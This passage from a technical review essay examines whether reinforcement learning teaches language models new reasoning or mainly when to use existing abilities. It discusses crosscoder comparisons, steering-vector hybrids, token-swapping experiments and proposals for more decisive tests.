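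"Emergent" is a strong word for what Park and colleagues measured, because training adds no heads and every emergent head already existed in the starting model. A head counts as emergent if its importance rises from just below the cut-off to just above it, even if its function hasn't changed. Park and colleagues also built each model's circuit from the typical opening of that model's own answers, so the circuits may differ in some heads because the texts differ.

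The interventions also don't settle whether training added a new skill. In a distilled 1.5B model, switching off the emergent heads lowered the score on AIME 2024 from 30.0 to 26.6 percent, a difference of one problem out of 30. Switching them off in the 7B version raised the score from 40.0 to 53.3 percent. Park and colleagues also took heads that had emerged after 100 steps of GRPO and changed their strength in the starting model. Strengthening them by 30 percent raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 56 to 60 percent, but halving their strength raised it to 63 percent. Since accuracy rose in both cases, it is hard to argue that these heads carry a new skill.

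Despite the title of their paper, Park and colleagues conclude that GRPO mostly makes better use of existing knowledge and pathways. They connect this with a 2025 finding by Mukherjee and colleagues that reinforcement learning changes only small subnetworks of a model's weights. But the size of a change doesn't determine its effect, as the program with one wrong sign showed.

### Old features in a new procedure

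A new procedure can consist entirely of familiar features connected in a new way, so even a perfect crosscoder that found only shared features would not show that the reasoning was old. In the Manufactoria example, the change was in where the robot went after a mismatch. The features for "one blue matched" and "mismatch" could be the same in both models, and only the step from one to the other would be new. A crosscoder trained on one layer records which features are active there, but not how the model computes one from another. Minder and colleagues also note that their method can't tell a new feature from an old one that has become active in new situations.

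Dictionaries also leave out a lot, and a new feature could be in the part they miss. The one in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* failed to account for about 52 percent of the variation in the activations. To measure how much this matters for Gemma, Minder and colleagues fed the base model's activations into the upper layers of the chat model and added what the crosscoder had learned about the difference between the two models. This removed 59 percent of the gap in predictions over full responses. Adding instead only the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder had failed to rebuild removed slightly more. The crosscoder did much better on the first few words of a response, but reasoning models do most of their reasoning later.

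Most of these runs were also short. Shi and colleagues trained on each problem once, which takes about 370 steps at 128 problems per step. On the Manufactoria puzzles, the sudden rise came later than that. The ProRL run was much longer, but it started from a distilled model, which may already have had the relevant features.

The most useful experiment would be one where the researcher already knows what is new. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* announces a synthetic benchmark of this kind in its abstract, with features known by construction, but reports no results for it. The invented grammar of Abdulsalam and colleagues would also be suitable, because the trained model merges steps in ways that pretraining certainly did not contain. If a crosscoder marked a feature for merged steps as specific to the trained model, then its failure to find such features in other experiments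 would be good evidence that they were absent. If it marked every feature in the grammar experiment as shared, the method could not detect this kind of new reasoning.

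## Rebuilding the trained model from the base model's parts

A base model may have the same features as the trained model and still be unable to solve a problem with them. A more direct test of its ability is to let it write the solution and nudge its activations at chosen moments, so that it starts a calculation or checks a result. If it then scores as well as the trained model, it must have been able to carry out the steps already, and training mainly taught it when to take them (the "when, not how" reading of reinforcement learning).

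### Steering vectors

The nudges are steering vectors, which an experimenter adds to a model's activations while it runs. The simplest way to find one is to average a layer's activations over passages that show some behaviour and subtract the average over all passages:

u = mean activation during the behaviour − mean activation overall.

If one of the numbers averages 0.9 while the model is backtracking (dropping its approach and trying another) and 0.2 overall, the vector has 0.7 in that place. Adding u should make backtracking more common, and subtracting u should make it rarer.

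In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) confirmed this for models distilled from R1. They had GPT-4o label sentences by function, computed a vector for each behaviour and tested the vectors on 50 new tasks. Adding the vectors increased backtracking and expressions of uncertainty, and subtracting them reduced both. But these models already backtracked, so the experiment didn't show what a base model can do.

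### Nine hybrid models

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, built hybrids in which a base model does the writing and a trained model decides how to steer it. The version they prepared for the 2026 ICML conference works like this:

1. The trained model writes solutions. A very small sparse autoencoder sorts their sentences into 5 to 15 kinds according to the model's activations, and a language model gives each kind a name, such as "Problem Decomposition" or "Numeric Calculation Steps".
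2. The base model reads these solutions. The experimenters mark every position where its likeliest next token differs from the one the trained model wrote.
3. They learn one steering vector for each kind. Training adjusts the vector so that adding it at the marked positions makes the base model more likely to write the trained model's token. A small network learns how strongly to apply it.
4. On a new problem, the base model writes while the trained model reads along. The trained model's activations determine which kind of step is due, and the hybrid adds that kind's vector to the base model's activations.

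The base model's own weights never change. The measure of success is the share of the gap that the hybrid recovers:

(hybrid accuracy − base accuracy) / (trained accuracy − base accuracy).

The Open-Reasoner-Zero project produced four of the nine trained models by applying reinforcement learning directly to Qwen2.5 base models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Hybrids for these four recovered about 76 percent of the gap on average, with steering on 5 to 12 percent of tokens. Hybrids for the other five recovered about 11 percent on average, even with steering on 12 to 24 percent of tokens. Those five include QwQ-32B, whose training mixed imitation and reinforcement. The other four were purely distilled, and their average was 8.5 percent.

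The conference abstract of *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* concludes that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms the base model already has, while distillation changes the mechanisms themselves. This agrees with the crosscoder comparisons, in which imitation added features and reinforcement learning added very few.

The average combines very different results on easy and hard problems. The 32B hybrid recovered 93.6 percent of the gap on GSM8K, with steering on 11.5 percent of tokens, but only 59.8 percent on MATH-500, with steering on 12.2 percent. The experiment doesn't show whether the base model lacks some of what the harder problems need or a handful of vectors is too crude to bring it out.

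Steering changes the result on a MATH-500 problem that asks for the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| if |ax² + bx + c| is at most 1 for every x from 0 to 1. The unsteered 32B base model gets it wrong. The hybrid writes some code, arrives at 1, remarks that this seems too low, and then tries a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1, which gives the correct answer, 17. Venhoff and colleagues present this as the hybrid checking its own work, and it did reject a wrong answer. But it gives no derivation for the three values, and Qwen models very probably saw much of MATH-500 in pretraining, so the steering may have led the model to recall the answer. Venhoff and colleagues kept MATH-500 out of the data for their vectors, but that doesn't rule out recall from pretraining.

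The prompt probably also makes the recovered share look larger. The base model and the hybrid got only "Answer the following question", while the trained model's prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning. Venhoff and colleagues chose the bare prompt so that any reasoning would have to come from the vectors, which is sensible for testing the vectors. But to judge what training added, the base model should also get its best prompt, since asking it to work in steps might have recovered some of the 76 percent without the vectors.

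### How much depends on timing

If training teaches a model when to act, steering in the wrong directions or towards the wrong kind of step should help much less. The first version of the paper tested this with Qwen2.5-32B as the base model and QwQ-32B as the trained one. That version of the hybrid also had a general vector, learned from random parts of the trained model's solutions, to capture their overall style.

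| Setting | Accuracy on MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|
| Base model | 63.4 |
| General vector only | 76.8 |
| General vector, with random directions in place of the learned ones | 77.2 |
| General vector and learned vectors, with the kind of step picked at random | 77.8 |
| Full hybrid | 84.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 86.4 |

The full hybrid gained 21 points, more than 13 of them from the general vector alone. Using the right vector at the right time added the other 7 or so. That difference is probably real, although the same base model scored 59.4 percent on the same benchmark in another of the paper's comparisons, so details of the set-up can change a score by a few points.

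These controls support the view that the base model already had much of the ability, because a single general nudge closed more than half of the gap. They give less support to the "when" half of the slogan, because only about a third of the hybrid's gain depended on choosing the right kind of step.

### Why the distilled models were hard to rebuild

The low recovery for distilled models may be due more to the method than to distillation. In the first version of the paper, hybrids for two of the same distilled models recovered 60 percent of the gap on MATH-500 at 14B and 57 percent at 32B. The hybrid for QwQ-32B recovered 91 percent. The trained models were the same in both versions, so changes in how the hybrids were built and tested must account for most of the drop in recovery.

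The first hybrid tried each vector at several strengths and kept whichever resulting token had the highest probability under the trained model, so the trained model directly influenced the wording. In the later version, a small network sets the strength instead. The prompt and the training data also changed, so it isn't possible to tell how much each change mattered.

The kinds of step that the autoencoder found may also be a poor fit for some models. In the later 14B hybrid, 82 percent of the steering on MATH-500 went to restating the problem, 17 percent to remarks about the model's own thinking, and almost none to calculation. Such a hybrid can't show whether the base model can do the other kinds of step.

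Another likely problem is that the solutions used to learn the vectors stopped at 2,048 tokens. Models distilled from R1 often write far more than that, so the vectors would mainly reflect the early parts of their reasoning.

Distilled models also differ from their base models in more places than models trained with reinforcement learning do. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), a study by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared the probabilities that a base model and its trained version gave to the next token. For one 32B model trained with reinforcement learning, the probabilities were almost identical at more than 98 percent of positions, and for another at more than 83 percent. A version trained by imitation differed at many more positions. A few vectors may therefore be enough to imitate a small change but not a large one, whatever either change consists of.

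### A signal the base model does not act on

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking in Llama-3.1-8B and the version of it distilled from R1. They found that the base model has a relevant direction but doesn't use it the way the distilled model does.

The distilled model wrote solutions to 300 problems, and GPT-4o marked the sentences where it backtracked. Ward and colleagues then had the base model read the same solutions. They averaged its activations at layer 10 over a few tokens roughly 8 to 13 positions before each backtracking sentence, then subtracted the overall average to get a direction that comes entirely from the base model's activations.

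Adding this direction to the distilled model made it write words such as "wait" and "hmm" much more often. Random noise and vectors for other kinds of sentences had much smaller effects. The base model didn't backtrack at all when given the same direction. A direction computed from the distilled model's activations had no effect on the base model either.

The two directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions would almost always have a similarity close to 0, so both models seem to represent much the same thing. The direction also doesn't simply raise the probability of the word "wait". In a post about the work, Ward, Lin and colleagues interpret it as a concept that the base model tracks but that only the distilled model has learned to use for backtracking. They tried to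 find out whether the concept is something like uncertainty, but got no clear result.

The result fits both views. The base model already has a signal that comes before a change of course, so training didn't have to build that part, which supports the view that the ability was already there. But the signal doesn't lead the base model to change course, even when it is strengthened. That missing link between signal and action supports the view that the reasoning is new.

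The result also seems to conflict with the claim that base models can perform each reasoning behaviour when steered. This may be because the two groups found their vectors differently. Ward and colleagues averaged naturally occurring activations. Venhoff and colleagues searched for any direction that would make the base model write the trained model's next token, which can find a direction that the base model never uses by itself. The choice of models may also matter. Ward and colleagues studied a distilled model, and the first hybrid built from the same pair recovered only 3.5 percent of the gap on MATH-500.

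This result comes from one pair of models and one behaviour. The direction is also active in much of the text where no backtracking follows, so it can only be part of the mechanism.

### What the trained model supplies

Every hybrid consults the trained model throughout a solution, so some of the reasoning may come from that model. As Venhoff and colleagues argue, 15 vectors can't hold the right wording for hundreds of different problems, but the trained model also makes new choices on every problem. In a 600-token solution with steering on 12 percent of tokens, it chooses among the 15 vectors 72 times. Those choices could carry up to about 280 bits, and an AIME answer takes only 10. It would be hard to spell out a number through nudges such as "calculate" and "restate", so the trained model is unlikely to pass on answers this way, but it could pass on a plan for the solution.

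The hybrids also involve more training than "no weight updates" suggests. For a 1.5B model, the network that sets the strengths has nearly 800,000 weights in its first layer alone. It can only turn vectors up or down, but even a few trained parameters can make a large difference. Morris and colleagues recovered much of a trained model's gain with 13 parameters.

Token-swapping experiments can mislead when they consult the trained model. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, both models always take their most likely token, and the trained model's token replaces the base model's wherever they disagree. Where they agree, the base model's token is also the trained model's, so the procedure writes out the trained model's answer. It therefore had to reproduce the trained model's score exactly, and would have done so even with a base model that knew no mathematics. The paper treats the exact match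 as evidence that the few replaced tokens cause the whole gain.

The experiment does show how little has to change. The models chose different tokens at only 1 to 4 percent of positions, and the trained model's choice was usually about second in the base model's ranking. Replacing the base model's token with a random one from its top 20 brought no improvement.

The test is less circular if the trained model supplies only some of the tokens and the base model samples the rest. In *Sparse but Critical*, an average of 38 tokens from a trained 32B model raised the base model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 8 to 25 percent, which was the trained model's level. Conversely, 29 tokens from the base model lowered the trained model's accuracy to 8 percent. A more strongly trained model, which scored about 45 percent, had to supply around 280 tokens per solution for the base model to match it.

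Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that such a mixture does more than copy the trained model. With 256 samples per problem, their token-swapping hybrid solved 67.5 percent of the 120 AIME problems, compared with 61.4 percent for the trained model and 61.6 percent for the base model. The hybrid's lead is statistically significant over the trained model but not quite over the base model. Sampling from the base model evidently contributed solutions that the trained model had become unlikely to write.

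### When to act, or what to do

Some of the evidence suggests that the base model's own uncertainty shows fairly well where to swap in the trained model's tokens. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* also made swaps wherever the base model was uncertain about the next token, without checking whether the two models disagreed. This matched the trained model's score for one of four model pairs and improved on the base model's score for the others. The trained model still had to supply the tokens, so what training added in this experiment is better described as which token to choose than when to choose it.

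The base model got worse when it copied a habit of the trained model by a fixed rule, without the trained model's choice of when to use it. The trained model in Zhang and colleagues' study writes "Wait" about 5.7 times per solution, so the researchers forced the base model to write it whenever a section heading followed a formula. Accuracy on AIME fell from 10.0 to 4.5 percent. Under another rule, all 282 solutions with six or more forced "Wait"s were wrong.

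Much of what the trained model supplies is ordinary wording rather than recognisable reasoning behaviour. Zhang and colleagues sorted 9,099 replaced tokens from successful solutions and found that about three quarters were ordinary changes of wording, while fewer than 3 percent were openings, pauses or similar words. They propose a sharper test of the "when" reading. It would keep only the reflective words at the positions the trained model chose, and compare the result with a rule that inserts them equally often.

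*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* describes a method that learns the choices without a trained model, which avoids the problem of borrowed reasoning. The base model writes a few hundred solutions to tens of problems. Light training then favours the tokens that led to correct answers, but only at positions where the base model was uncertain. On mathematics benchmarks, the resulting models matched or beat versions trained with full reinforcement learning. This is better evidence for elicitation than any of the hybrids, although the method still uses information about which answers were correct.

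Even if training taught the model only when to take each step, that might be the new reasoning. A student who can substitute, factorise and integrate by parts, but can't tell which an integral needs, will fail most of a calculus exam. If a course fixes that, few people would say the student could already do calculus. The arithmetic puzzles of Park and colleagues raised the same difficulty, since their models could write every shape of expression before training but rarely picked the right one. The hybrids can show that the base model could already take the separate steps, but not whether choosing among them well counts as a new ability.

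### A problem the base model never solves

The average share of the accuracy gap that a hybrid recovers doesn't show whether it solves anything new. Suppose a base model always solves 200 of 500 problems, solves another 200 half of the time and never solves the last 100. Its accuracy is 60 percent. The trained model always solves the first 400 and solves the last 100 half of the time, so it scores 90 percent. A hybrid that always solves the first 400 and none of the rest scores 80 percent. It recovers two thirds of the gap without solving any problem that the base model never solved.

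Zhang and colleagues come closest to the right comparison, with a token-swapping hybrid that solved 19 problems the base model had failed 16 times in a row. But 16 failures are compatible with a success probability of up to 17 percent, and the hybrid succeeded in only about 12 percent of its attempts at these problems. On a small set of the hardest problems, swapping in the trained model's tokens led to 3 correct solutions out of 480, and swapping in random tokens led to none. That difference is too small to show that the trained model's tokens helped.

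A decisive experiment would use problems that the trained model solves regularly but the base model fails in every one of, say, 10,000 attempts under its best prompts. That would put the base model's success probability below about 0.0003. The vectors would have to come from other problems, and the trained model could choose only the kind of step, never the token. If the hybrid solved these problems regularly, the base model must have been able to carry out every step, and training would have added only the choice of steps, which would be strong evidence for "when, not how". Running the hybrid with a sequence of choices taken from a different problem would show whether the choices contained a plan for the original problem.

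The next step would be to replace the trained model with a rule that reads only the base model's activations. If the hybrid still succeeded, the base model would also have contained the information needed to choose the steps.

A failure by the hybrid would be harder to interpret, as the distilled models show. It would be evidence of a missing ability only if the same hybrid succeeded on problems of similar length and difficulty that the base model sometimes solves.
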